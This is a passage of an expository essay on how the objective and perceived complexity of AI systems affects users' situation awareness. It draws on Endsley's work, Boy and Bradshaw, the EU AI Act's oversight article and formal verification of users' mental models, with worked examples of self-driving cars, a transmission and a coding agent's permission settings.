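# Perceived and objective complexity of AI systems and their effect on users' situation awareness

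## What objective complexity, perceived complexity and situation awareness mean

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. Military aircrew reportedly used the term before researchers did, and the engineer Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1988. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use it to explain why skilled operators sometimes make bad decisions. When the machine includes an AI system, the operator also has to understand the AI itself. How hard that is depends on both the system's objective complexity (how complicated it is) and its perceived complexity (how complicated it seems to the person using it), which can differ widely.

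A self-driving car supervised by a person behind the wheel has nearly everything an ordinary car has, plus extra sensors, software that combines their readings, software that plans a path, and diagnostics that check the rest. On a clear motorway the driver notices almost none of this, because the car is just keeping to its lane, which looks simple. If unmapped roadworks then block the way, a notification shows several alternative routes, and the driver has to compare them while still being responsible for the car. The driver now perceives much more of the car's complexity, although the machinery hasn't changed.

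### Situation awareness and its three levels

Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels. Level 1, perception, is noticing the things in the surroundings that matter. Level 2, comprehension, is putting those things together and seeing what they imply for one's goals. Level 3, projection, is working out what they will do in the near future. A driver who sees orange cones and a lorry alongside has level 1. Realising that the lane is about to close and that the lorry will have to merge is level 2, and judging that the gap will be gone in five seconds is level 3. A driver can stop at any level, but it is much harder to reach a higher level without the lower ones.

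Situation awareness in this sense is a state of knowledge, separate from the looking and checking that produce it and from the decision that follows. A driver may know exactly what is happening and still brake badly, or have no idea and avoid a crash by luck. Critics have called the concept circular because people explain a crash by lost awareness and then cite the crash as proof that awareness was lost. This criticism is fair when people infer awareness from the outcome, but it is much weaker when researchers measure awareness separately, for instance by pausing a simulator and asking the driver what is around the car.

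Knowing the road is one thing and knowing the car another. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes awareness of the world and the system that a person needs for the task itself from awareness of the AI, which a person needs in order to oversee it. Endsley also lists awareness of how the human and the AI are dividing the work, which in the car mostly comes down to knowing who is steering. The same three levels apply to the road and to the AI:

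| Level | What the driver must know about the road | What the driver must know about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | There are cones ahead and a lorry alongside | Lane following is on, and a warning light shows a dirty camera |
| 2. Comprehension | The lane is closing and the lorry must merge | The software has not detected the cones and is steering by the painted line |
| 3. Projection | The gap will be gone in a few seconds | The car will hold its course until the driver steers |

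*Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives a fuller list of what awareness of an AI system includes: the system's status, goals and assignments, the validity of its underlying data, the confidence level of its outputs, whether it can handle the task at hand, and what it will do next. A driver can see very little of this by watching the road, and may not know even the most basic item, the system's status. If lane following drops out and only cruise control remains, a driver who has not noticed still believes that the software is steering. Researchers use the term mode confusion for this mistaken belief about which operating state a system is in.

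Awareness of the road and awareness of the AI can also diverge. In a survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, which Endsley cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, but 45% reported more complacency, 21% reported relying on it too much, and 15% reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley attributes these mixed results to awareness becoming more variable. Because the software steers, drivers have more chance to look around, which may improve their awareness at times. At other times, complacency, low engagement and scant information about what Autopilot is doing make it worse. The 46% figure is weak evidence that awareness improved, because Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their awareness correlate very poorly with objective tests of it.

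### System, operational and apparent complexity

Endsley distinguishes system, operational and apparent complexity. For a car, these are the complexity of the car itself, of driving it and of the screen on its dashboard.

In this account, objective complexity, or system complexity, grows with the number and variety of a system's parts, the links among them, and how fast and unpredictably their states change. It does not depend on who uses the system. By this standard, a self-driving car is far more complex than an ordinary one.

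Operational complexity is how complicated the user's task is. On a clear motorway, it is lower for the self-driving car than for an ordinary car because the driver no longer steers or manages the speed. But the driver now has to supervise the car, which is not always easy. As Endsley recounts, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation often reduces manual work most of the time but increases mental work at critical moments. The roadworks are such a moment, so the car's operational complexity is low for long stretches and then jumps, while its system complexity stays the same.

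Apparent complexity is how complicated the system is as its interface presents it, and Endsley divides it further.

- Cognitive complexity is how much reasoning a person needs to get from what the interface shows to what the system is doing. A steering-wheel icon that is blue whenever the software steers asks for little. If the same icon also turns blue when steering is merely available, the driver has to remember a rule and check a second indicator.
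- Display complexity concerns the amount of information on the screen, how densely and in what groups it appears, and how quickly it changes. A dashboard that drew every object the sensors detect would score high.
- Task complexity, in this narrower sense, is the number of steps and choices that the interface demands for a given goal. Accepting a new route might take one tap, or it might take a menu, a comparison of three maps and a confirmation.

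This last item comes from the taps and menus the designer chose. It is easy to confuse with operational complexity, which comes from the task of getting round the roadworks and exists whatever the screen looks like.

Designers can make a system seem less complex without changing the system itself, and drivers usually welcome this. But a simple interface may leave out information the user needs. Endsley makes this point about chatbots. People usually judge information by cues such as its source, how recent it is, and whether other data conflict with it. A fluent answer in plain language can lack all of these cues, even though the system may have combined material of very uneven quality to produce it. The answer is easy to read but lacks level 1 information about the AI. Researchers disagree about how much complexity a display should show, and one proposal is to organize the display by Endsley's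 three levels.

### Two senses of perceived complexity

System complexity is a property of the machine, operational complexity of the job, and apparent complexity of the interface. Perceived complexity is a property of the user, and the literature uses the term to mean either how demanding the system feels to use or how complicated the user thinks its internal workings are.

The effort a system seems to take to use and how complicated the user believes it is can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new owner spends a month with a self-driving car. In the first week, every small correction of the wheel is alarming and supervising is tiring. By the fourth week, supervising is routine and feels like less effort. But the owner has also read that parts of the software learned from examples instead of following rules written by hand, and now thinks the car is much more complicated than before.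 If asked at the start and end of the month how complex the system is, the owner could give a lower or a higher rating the second time, depending on whether they took the question to be about effort or about how the car works. The car's heating controls show the reverse pattern. They may take six taps to adjust, while the driver believes, more or less correctly, that they control just a heater and a fan.

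Older work tends to mix objective and perceived complexity. In *Human-Centered Development of Perceived Complexity Criteria*, Boy (2008) drafted a guide for the French civil aviation authority, based on interviews and group sessions with 24 pilots, engineers, certification experts and human-factors specialists. The guide defines perceived complexity as the complexity of flight-deck equipment "as perceived by a pilot", but then shortens this to "equipment complexity", omitting the pilot. The criteria are similarly broad. They cover internal complexity (the system's maturity, flexibility and automation), interface complexity (information density, alarm handling and the consistency of the controls) and task complexity (the number of subtasks, their difficulty and risk, and mode management). The list would be useful to an inspector examining a cockpit. It is less useful for studying how perceived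 complexity affects situation awareness, because Boy includes the pilot's situation awareness among the criteria, and a measure that already contains awareness cannot show whether complexity affects it.

Boy also treats easy-to-use artifacts as having low complexity. The self-driving car is a counterexample, at least if complexity includes the car's internal workings.

*Determinants and Consequences of Perceived Complexity in Human‐Computer Interaction* offers a narrower and more workable idea. Earlier studies of interfaces had contradictory results, and the paper proposes perceived complexity as the missing step between what is on the screen and how well people perform. It examined a system's presentation mode and the number of windows it uses. Both are features of the display, so the result applies much more to the effort users feel than to their beliefs about how the system works.

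### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Mason and colleagues, 2023) describes mental models as knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. Perceived complexity, in the sense of a belief about how complex a system is, is in effect a summary of the person's mental model of that system. For example, someone who pictures the lane-following software as having two parts thinks it is simple.

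Mental models last longer than situation awareness. The National Academies distinguish a situation model, which a person updates from moment to moment, from the more general and slower-changing mental model behind it. For example, a driver's situation model includes the fact that the car is following the lane now, while the mental model includes the knowledge that the car follows a lane by finding the painted lines, which the driver keeps from trip to trip.

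Objective complexity can reduce situation awareness in two ways. It can affect level 1 directly, when the display shows so much that the driver misses the one item that matters. It can also make it harder for the driver to form a good mental model of the system. According to Endsley, a mental model directs attention to relevant information and helps combine that information into comprehension and projection. For example, a driver who sees the painted lines fade needs a model of the system to understand that lane following is becoming unreliable and may soon stop. Levels 2 and 3 can therefore suffer even if the display is clear and the driver is watching it.

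Endsley argues that AI makes this harder than older automation did. An expert can look up the rules of a rule-based autopilot, but a system built by machine learning has no such list, and even its developers often do not know which features of a situation its outputs depend on. Users have to build a mental model from experience, and Endsley cites work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily adopt very inaccurate models of AI systems and keep them even when corrected. The system may also change, as when an update alters how a car behaves at roundabouts and makes the driver's correct model wrong, possibly without the driver hearing of it.

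Training could supply the model instead. Casner and Hutchins observe in *What Do We Tell Drivers* (2019) that training for partly automated cars amounts to extra pages in an owner's manual that hardly anyone opens. They compare this with airlines, where cockpit automation prevented many familiar kinds of crash but introduced new ones. On their account, the crash rate fell to near zero only after a concerted effort to teach pilots about the automation and about themselves. Other parts of aviation improved over the same decades, so training may not deserve all the credit.

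The distinction between awareness and mental models also applies to two remedies, transparency and explanation. Transparency means showing a system's current state, reasons and expected actions while it works. An explanation describes why the system gave an output, or how it works in general. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) links transparency to awareness in the moment, and explanation mainly to better mental models, which improve awareness later. A driver approaching the cones has time to notice a signal that the software has not detected them, but can study an explanation of how it detects cones only after parking.

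### Underestimated and overestimated complexity

A user may believe a system is simpler than it is (underestimated complexity) or more complicated than it is (overestimated complexity). The harms described next for each are predictions from the theory and are not themselves evidence.

Suppose the driver thinks that the car just follows the white lines, when the software also follows the vehicle in front whenever the lines are faint. On most days both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the driver has no reason to doubt the simpler one. But if the lines are faint and the lorry ahead drifts towards an exit, the car will go with it. Underestimating complexity is therefore expected to harm situation awareness at level 3, projection, in the conditions that the driver's understanding leaves out. It may also harm level 1, since a driver who doesn't know that the lorry matters will not check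 whether the software is tracking it. Many simplifications are harmless because they leave out only details that the driver doesn't need to supervise the software, such as how it merges camera and radar readings.

Overestimating a system's complexity should first impair situation awareness at level 2. Suppose a car slows down outside a school because its map shows a lower speed limit, but the driver concludes that the software has recognised children and is allowing for them. The driver has perceived the event correctly but attributed it to more complex processing than took place. This leads to a wrong projection at level 3, because the driver will now expect the car to slow for children on a street without that limit, and may watch the pavement less. Other drivers who believe a system is very complicated might decide that they cannot understand it and stop trying to predict it, in which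 case they make no projection at all.

Overestimating a system's complexity is different from trusting it too much, although the example of the school makes the two look alike. A person can distrust software because they think it is extremely complicated. The driver who thinks that the car just follows white lines may trust it completely because so little seems able to go wrong. We therefore cannot infer from someone's excessive trust in an AI system whether they overestimate or underestimate its complexity.

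A person can also underestimate the complexity of one part of a system and overestimate that of another. On a single journey, a driver might think that lane following is simpler than it is and that the car's slowing outside the school is more complex than it is.

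## Arguments about how much of a system's complexity users should see

Designers hide most of a system's objective complexity from its users. Nobody seriously proposes showing all of it, but people disagree about how much to show and when. Users may form too simple a picture of the system if they see too little, or miss the one item that matters if they see too much. Most of the arguments on either side are theoretical, and many draw on experience with aircraft.

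### Hiding the complexity of reliable systems

Boy and Bradshaw (2006), in *Perceived complexity versus internal complexity*, argue that operators need access to a system's internal complexity (their term for objective complexity) until the system is fully mastered, robust and reliable. Once it is robust and reliable enough for routine use, they say, its internal complexity is no longer useful and designers should hide it. They compare this to a magician who has perfected a trick and would gain nothing by showing the strings.

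The argument for the rule is that people who delegate a job have no reason to ask how it was done until the work goes wrong. They then want to know how it was done, and can fix the problem only if they understand what they find. Boy and Bradshaw connect this to the long training of airline pilots, who have to be experts because an aircraft can fail in many ways. They also observe that automated equipment often seemed very complex when it was new and much less so once it had matured. Perceived complexity here mainly means the effort of using the equipment, although Boy and Bradshaw did not measure it.

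Hiding the internals does not by itself make a system easy to use. Boy and Bradshaw complain that designers concentrate on automating the task and forget that the operator now also has to deal with the automation. A driver who no longer steers still has to find out whether the software is steering. If finding out is awkward, the automated car may feel more complex than an ordinary one.

Boy and Bradshaw argue against stripping the display to a minimum. Borrowing from control engineering, they ask whether a system is observable (its outputs are enough to work out what it is doing) and controllable (its inputs are enough to make it do something else). If an interface has *n* outputs and an operator normally needs only *p* of them, the other *n* − *p* are redundant, and Boy and Bradshaw want designers to choose these for abnormal situations. Cockpits, for example, have duplicate instruments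 for the captain and co-pilot, and traditional instruments that repeat some of the digital readings. Operators of highly automated systems need a further kind of redundancy, because they can no longer work out from the system's state why it is in that state or how to change it.

The aim is what Boy and Bradshaw call cognitive stability, meaning that a system tends to bring its user back to normal after an error or failure, as the undo command does in a word processor. Undo does not show users how the program works, so users can sometimes recover from an error without seeing a system's inner workings.

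Their discussion also suggests that hiding some details is more dangerous than hiding others. They quote earlier work by Jordan and Rosenbaum on why systems with many parts are hard to control. A controller can use one method repeatedly if the parts are independent, but not if the setting of one part changes the effect of another. For example, a driver can learn the wipers and the headlights separately. But if lane following depends on both the painted lines and the vehicle in front, a driver who knows about each may still not know which one the car will follow when the two diverge. Hiding how the two interact could do more harm than hiding a whole component that works independently.

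### Systems that are reliable on most inputs

The rule works well for something like the electronics that control a car's engine. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that is right nearly all the time but fails on a few inputs that nobody can list in advance. Suppose lane-following software handles 9,999 of every 10,000 stretches of road correctly, but mistakes a seam of fresh tar for a lane marking on the other one. The software's high average reliability doesn't help a driver on that stretch, where it may make the same mistake every day.

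Boy and Bradshaw nearly make this objection themselves. They accept that even "ultra-safe" systems such as airliners can be unsafe in particular situations with real people operating them, and that engineers cannot even estimate the probability of the most serious failures. This concession damages their argument, because designers cannot know when a system is reliable enough for them to hide its workings if nobody can estimate how likely its worst failure is.

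A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than one might expect. After *n* independent trips without a failure, a standard statistical bound puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ten thousand trips without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about three in ten thousand, and even this bound assumes that later trips will resemble the earlier ones.

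Boy and Bradshaw's rule allows a system's internal complexity to be hidden from users only if somebody has mastered the system. Machine-learning systems are often obscure even to their developers, so under this rule their users should be able to see the internal complexity. But the internals of a neural network are a vast collection of numbers, which would be useless to a driver. Researchers have built tools that translate these internals into more readable forms, such as a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced an output. According to Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, these tools have often helped developers more than end users, who still have to work out for themselves how the system might behave in a new situation.

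The rule looks better if designers apply it from moment to moment, so that the car shows very little on a clear motorway and more when it reaches conditions it handles badly. Endsley likewise wants AI systems that can detect situations they cannot handle and ask for help. This would cover many failures, but only those the software can detect. If the software classifies the tar as a lane marking with high confidence, the display will not change.

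For failures of this kind, the driver has to know beforehand what the software relies on. Telling drivers that it steers by anything that looks like a painted line reveals almost nothing about its internals, but is enough to make them wary of fresh tar. So with AI that is mostly reliable, showing users the conditions under which it fails is probably more useful than showing them how it works. Designers need a more exact test to decide which other details they can safely leave out, and formal analysis offers one.

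Boy and Bradshaw propose dealing with unforeseeable failures through training and experience, helped by studying past disasters and near misses. This is reasonable for an aircraft that stays the same for years, but less reassuring for software, because each update may change which inputs it fails on.

### The automation conundrum

Boy and Bradshaw treat reliability as a reason to show the user less. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), however, Endsley argued that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum. "More automation" can mean automating more functions, running for longer, handling longer sequences of tasks or leaving less to the human at each step.

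Part of the explanation is that people are bad at watching things that rarely go wrong. *Complexity Decreases Situation Awareness, Increases Human Error*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reports a talk in which Endsley said people lose vigilance after about 20 to 30 minutes. Sometimes designers have also removed information people need to monitor the system. But even when people are actively looking at a screen that shows all the data, they understand the situation more slowly than if they were doing the work by hand, so a better display can solve only part of the problem.

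If the conundrum is right, users are least ready for a failure at the point where Boy and Bradshaw would hide the system's complexity. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the car's software fails on one trip in 100 and the driver catches 95% of the failures, which leaves five uncaught failures in 10,000 trips. An improved version fails on only one trip in 1,000, but the driver is now less attentive and catches just 40% of the failures. That leaves six uncaught failures in 10,000 trips, so the car is slightly more dangerous even though its software fails a tenth as often.

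The same arithmetic shows the limits of the conundrum. The rate of uncaught failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver misses. In the example, that share starts at 5%, so it can rise at most twentyfold. If the software becomes more than twenty times as reliable, there will be fewer uncaught failures even if the driver is asleep. The conundrum is therefore most worrying for systems that are reliable enough to make users less attentive but still need users to catch failures.

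This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, which may overstate the advantage of the more reliable system. Endsley also cites the "lumberjack effect", described by Sebok and Wickens, in which automation improves performance in routine situations but can make outcomes more catastrophic in unusual ones.

### Endsley's ironies of AI

Bainbridge described the ironies of automation in 1983, and Endsley adds five that are specific to AI. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The other four describe problems that get worse as AI improves, so if they are true, this progress makes them more relevant.

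| As AI becomes more... | users become less able to... |
|---|---|
| intelligent and adaptive | understand how the system works |
| capable | compensate for its shortcomings |
| intelligent, and so more obscure | identify its limitations and biases and decide when to use it |
| natural in how it communicates | judge how trustworthy it is |

The irony about understanding concerns objective complexity most directly. Machine learning does make an accurate mental model harder to build, but better AI need not be harder to predict. An improved lane follower might have more complicated internals and still surprise its driver less, because it does what a sensible driver would do in more situations. The driver would predict the car better even though they could explain it less well. Level 3 situation awareness depends on prediction rather than explanation, at least until the car meets a situation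 that the improvement didn't cover.

The irony about compensating explains why users don't just pay more attention when they need to. People often watch an unreliable system more closely when it is likely to perform poorly, and they act cautiously when they believe their own awareness is poor. Both habits depend on noticing the problem, but people are poor judges of their own awareness, so a driver who has lost track of what the car is doing may feel no need to check.

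An AI system's biases and limitations are hard to identify partly because users do not judge independently of it. According to Endsley, they tend to anchor on its recommendation and then gather information for or against it, which leads to confirmation bias. This complicates any proposal to show users more of the system, because a list of reasons beside a recommendation might help them find a mistake or might just give them more grounds for agreeing.

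The last irony concerns the apparent simplicity of a chatbot's fluent answers. Endsley cites a test from January 2023 in which researchers gave ChatGPT 100 topics associated with known misinformation and it produced false narratives for 80 of them. That figure is too old to describe current chatbots, and Endsley expected chatbots to get better at filtering out false information. But whatever the error rate, as long as some answers are wrong and all are equally fluent, users cannot tell which are wrong by how they read.

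### Organising what users see by level of awareness

Designers need a way to choose what to show, since neither hiding everything nor showing everything works. One proposal is to organise the display by the three levels of situation awareness. It comes from a literature review that found 6,897 articles on situation awareness from 2006 to 2021 and kept 133 on its causes or effects when people interact with AI. From these, the reviewers identified tensions between automation and human agency, between a system's uncertainty and its user's confidence, and between a system's objective complexity and the complexity its user perceives.

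The reviewers expect situation awareness to ease this last tension in two ways. First, it would give designers a structure for deciding what to display. A designer would sort the system's information into what the system has detected, how it interprets this and what it predicts will happen, and then display only what the current task requires. At the roadworks, the car might show that it has detected a barrier, that the barrier blocks the planned route, and that it will stop in 200 metres unless the driver chooses another route. It would not show the thousands of sensor readings behind these statements.

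The other way is to let users move between abstract and detailed views. The reviewers draw on construal level theory, a psychological account of how people think about the same event more or less abstractly. For example, "getting home" and "taking the second exit" can describe the same drive, and each is useful for a different decision. On a clear motorway, the driver may only need to know that the car is working within its limits. When the route is blocked, the driver needs enough detail to choose a route, which a vague warning would not provide, but a long technical account would distract from the road.

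Ecological interface design, an older approach, has a similar aim. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish control by skill, by rule and by knowledge, which roughly mean acting automatically, following a familiar if-then rule and reasoning from an understanding of the system. They want an interface that supports all three without ever forcing people to think harder than the task requires. This usefully corrects Boy and Bradshaw's rule by separating having information available from having to attend to it. A car, for example, could keep a detailed view one tap away without showing it to a driver who is only following a lane.

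The reviewers inferred their proposal from studies of many different systems and described how they expected situation awareness to change, but they did not test it. Some of the evidence they cite points to a limit, since showing people more about a complex environment improved their understanding only until the information began to change too quickly. Trials of transparency test more directly whether showing users more helps.

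### Whether low perceived complexity is a good aim

The reviewers mostly treat lower perceived complexity as a goal, but users may also perceive little complexity because they underestimate the system. A driver who thinks that the car just follows white lines, for example, finds it very simple. If low perceived complexity were the measure of success, this misunderstanding would count as a success, and designers could encourage it by replacing every warning with a green tick.

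The reviewers' own text contains a reasonable reply. They note that users may see a system as simpler than it is. They also warn that an oversimplified presentation may reduce transparency, while a complicated one takes up too much of the user's attention, so they call for a trade-off. They expect perceived complexity to fall because users' awareness improves. On this reading, the aim is for people to find the system simple because they understand it.

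That is a better aim, but a rating of perceived complexity can't show whether a designer has achieved it. Two drivers might both call the car simple, one because they know what it relies on and the other because they have never thought about it. To tell them apart, the designer would have to test what they know separately, such as by asking what the car will do if the lane lines disappear.

The reviewers also conflate two senses of perceived complexity, the effort a system demands of users and their beliefs about how it works. Reducing effort is a good aim for designers, provided that users don't lose information they need. For users' beliefs, the aim should be accuracy, so a driver who underestimates the car's complexity should come to see it as more complicated.

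The distinction matters most in an emergency. The reviewers recommend minimizing perceived complexity when something unexpected happens on the road, which makes sense for reducing effort because the driver has very little time. But Boy and Bradshaw would say that this is exactly when an operator needs to know what is happening inside the system. One compromise is to show only the essential information on the live display and leave the full explanation for later. For example, "Lane markings lost, steer now" gives the driver a cause and an instruction.

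### Simplicity, confusion and the number of features

Don Norman, a cognitive scientist known for writing about design, distinguishes complexity from confusion. He argues that people can live with complexity when it reflects what they need to do and they can make sense of it, and that they really object to being confused. A trained pilot need not find a complex cockpit confusing, and a simple display can still confuse people, as the steering-wheel icon does by being blue in two different states. Norman's distinction is a good argument against removing information just to make a screen look clean. It is less useful when users underestimate a system's complexity, as the driver with the white-lines theory does, because that driver isn't confused.

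Endsley's design advice covers both the system and its display. For the system, Endsley warns against "complexity creep". Companies choose a system with 15 features over one with 12 because they assume more features are better, then use only a small part of it and often misinterpret how it works. Leaving out features is the most direct remedy for complexity because it simplifies the system itself as well as its appearance. This is harder to do with a general-purpose AI model, whose abilities are not a list of separate features that a buyer can choose to leave out.

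Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* sets out interface principles for the complexity that remains. The interface should make the automation's state, modes and limits stand out, and it should support the user through mode changes, especially an unexpected return to manual control. It should also show what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Following these principles adds information to the screen, which can conflict with other common advice, such as making displays less dense. A sensible approach is to first cut whatever serves none of the user's goals, then see how much room is left.

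Popular AI products tend to put ease of use first. *The Simplicity Paradox* compares ChatGPT, Google Translate and Spotify using John Maeda's laws of simplicity, including "reduce" and "organise". It concludes that each product makes something complicated feel familiar but also hides something. ChatGPT's conversational design hides its sources, Google Translate glosses over cultural nuance, and Spotify hides how it chooses songs. The paper favours "seamful" design, which deliberately reveals a system's flaws and uncertainty. The paper analyses only designs, so it cannot show that users misunderstand these products or that seamful design would help.

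The three cases also differ in how much the hidden part matters. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley said that people can live with a bad film recommendation, and that the problems start in high-risk settings. A listener who doesn't know how Spotify works can still skip a song, but someone who relies on a translated medicine label may never discover that the translation was wrong. How much users need to see therefore depends on how often the system makes mistakes, and on whether users would notice them and could undo them.

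### What EU law requires an overseer to understand

The EU's AI Act makes part of this argument a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for ranking job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor their operation. The overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely.

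The original proposal was more demanding and would have required overseers to be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021). Nobody fully understands a large machine-learning system, so lawmakers replaced this impossible standard with one that a provider might meet. The new wording is also closer to what an overseer needs. A recruiter needs to know if the software handles career breaks badly, but doesn't have to know how it calculates a ranking. The article does not specify which limitations are relevant, and it qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate".

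The article covers all three levels of situation awareness in some form. Monitoring requires perception, and interpreting the output requires comprehension. The article doesn't mention prediction, but it calls for overseers to detect "unexpected performance", which requires some idea of what to expect.

Article 14 covers overseers' attention in less detail. They must be enabled to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. If the automation conundrum holds, knowing about this tendency will not be enough to prevent it. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This adds a human check without assuming that the people checking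 understand the system's internals.

None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities' arrangements. Under the amended *Article 113*, the section containing Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because they fall under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

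## Formal analysis of how simple a user's picture can be

Formal verification techniques check a mathematical model of a system against an exact statement of what the system must do. They can sometimes prove which details an interface or manual can safely leave out. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* uses them to check whether a user's simplified picture of a machine can ever mislead the user about something the task depends on. If it can't, the picture is an adequate user model, even if it leaves out a lot.

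The analysis has no human subjects, so it does not measure perceived complexity in either sense. It is closer to the sense that concerns beliefs, because it compares the number of states a machine has with the number in the user's picture of it. It does not consider how much effort the machine takes to use.

### The machine, the task, the interface and the user's model

The method needs four descriptions, including one of the machine. The machine is described as a set of states, such as the modes of an autopilot, and transitions between them. An event triggers each transition. Some events come from the user, such as button presses, and others happen automatically. Heymann and Degani assume that the machine is deterministic, so a given event in a given state always leads to the same next state.

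The task specification sorts the machine's states into classes that the user has to tell apart. The user must typically know at all times which class the machine is in and which it will enter next. Knowing the next class is projection, or level 3 situation awareness, applied to the machine. The user need not distinguish states within a class unless the difference will matter later.

The interface determines which events the user sees. An observed event has its own signal. In a self-driving car, the driver switching on lane following is an observed event. A masked event shares a signal with others, so the user learns that one of them has happened but not which. For example, the same chime might mean either a dirty camera or a blocked radar. An unobserved event has no signal. A switch between two methods of merging sensor readings would normally be unobserved.

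The user's model is a smaller set of states and transitions, which the user learns from the manual or training. Its transitions carry the labels that the interface displays, because those are all the user can see.

An analyst then runs the machine and the user's model side by side. When an observed event happens, both move. When a masked event happens, the machine follows the particular event and the user's model follows the shared signal. When an unobserved event happens, the machine moves and the user's model stays where it is. The analyst records every pair of states that the two can reach together and looks for two kinds of trouble:

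- In an error state, the user's model indicates the wrong class, which is mode confusion.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a transition that the interface announces but the user's model doesn't contain. The user sees a signal that, according to the manual, cannot occur.

If neither kind is reachable, the user's model is correct for the task. A machine with *m* states and a user's model with *n* can form at most *m* × *n* pairs, so for a small machine a computer can check them all. This is the main advantage over testing an interface in a simulator, where a bad sequence may never come up. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe model checking, the most automated form of the technique, which searches all the states of a model. When it finds a violation, it shows the designer the steps that led to it.

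### A three-speed transmission

Heymann and Degani apply the method to a simplified version of a transmission proposed for a vehicle. The driver moves a lever up or down to change between low, medium and high speed. Within each speed, the transmission shifts automatically between torque modes. Low has three modes (L1, L2 and L3), medium has two (M1 and M2) and high has three (H1, H2 and H3). The transmission therefore has eight states, and there are 18 transitions between them. The driver has to know which speed the transmission is in and which speed it will change to at the next push of the lever.

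The obvious picture, which has one state for each of the three speeds and hides the automatic shifts, works in medium and high but not in low. Pushing the lever up from low leads to medium if the transmission is in L1 or L2, and straight to high if it is in L3, so a driver who sees only "Low" cannot tell which will happen.

A designer might try to repair this by displaying the automatic shifts and splitting low into two modes, "Low-1" and "Low-2". The driver expects pushing the lever up to lead to medium from Low-1 and to high from Low-2. If the transmission starts in L1 and the driver's picture in Low-1, an automatic up-shift moves the transmission to L2 and the picture to Low-2. The driver then pushes the lever up and expects high, but the transmission goes to medium. The analysis reaches this error state after two events.

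The four-state picture is more detailed than the three-state one but arguably worse, because it leaves the driver confident and sometimes wrong. A driver with the three-state picture at least knows that the outcome is uncertain. The fault is also easy to miss in testing, because the driver's prediction is right after zero or two automatic up-shifts and wrong after one.

### A coding agent with three permission states

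The same method can be used on the permission settings of an AI agent. In this invented example, a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code on the user's computer, has two settings. In Ask, it prompts for approval before every command. In Auto, it prompts only before commands that use the network. Each network prompt in Auto has a box marked "don't ask again". Once the user ticks it, the agent stops prompting until the user returns to Ask, which clears the tick. The company that runs the agent can also switch between two back-end models, A and B, at any time. The three permission states (Ask, Auto, and Auto with the box ticked) and the two models give six machine states.

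The user's task is to know at all times which commands will prompt. The states therefore fall into three classes, depending on whether every command prompts, only network commands prompt, or no command prompts.

The user, however, pictures just two states, Ask and Auto, and thinks that the tick applies only to the command on the screen. Running the machine and this picture together gives the following sequence:

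| Event | Machine's state | User's picture | Is the picture wrong about prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Ask, model A | Ask | No |
| The user switches to Auto | Auto, model A | Auto | No |
| The company switches models | Auto, model B | Auto | No |
| A network command prompts, and the user ticks the box | Auto with tick, model B | Auto | Yes |

The last row is an error state. The agent's next network command, which might upload a file, will run without a prompt, although the user is counting on a prompt as the chance to object. The user may not discover the mistake for a long time, because in this picture a lack of prompts just means that the agent isn't using the network. (If the picture had no transition for the tick at all, the analysis would report a blocking state instead.)

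The three states Ask, Auto, and Auto with tick are enough to correct this. Switching the back-end model never moves the machine between them, and every other event affects prompting in the same way whichever model is running. A user who has never heard of the back-end models will therefore always predict the prompts correctly. Two states would not be enough, because the task requires distinguishing three classes.

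In the table, the user did not know about the model switch or the effect of the tick, but only ignorance of the tick's effect did any harm. Hiding complexity is harmless when the hidden differences do not matter to the task. This rule is more precise than Boy and Bradshaw's proposal to hide whatever is reliable. Their proposal would hide the effect of the tick box because the box works perfectly every time, although its effect is what the user most needs to know about.

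Whether a difference matters depends on the task as much as on the machine. If the user only needs to know whether commands that stay off the network will prompt, the original two-state picture is adequate, because those commands never prompt in Auto, with or without the tick. But if the user must also make sure that only model A sees a client's code, all six states matter. A designer can therefore call an interface adequate only for particular tasks, and it may stop being adequate when people start using the agent for something else.

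A small change to the rules can also change how many states the user needs to distinguish. Suppose that returning to Ask only suspended the tick. Every command would still prompt in Ask, so Ask would look the same with or without a stored tick. But the next switch to Auto would bring network prompts in one case and no prompts in the other. The user would therefore need four states, including two for Ask.

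### Deriving the smallest adequate model

Designers who propose and test one picture after another might never find an adequate one, and if they did, they would not know whether a simpler one existed. Heymann and Degani therefore devised a procedure that derives the smallest adequate models from the machine and the task. They also published it as a journal article in 2007.

It rests on a definition of when the user can safely treat two machine states as one. States *p* and *q* are compatible if they meet both of these conditions:

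1. *p* and *q* belong to the same class.
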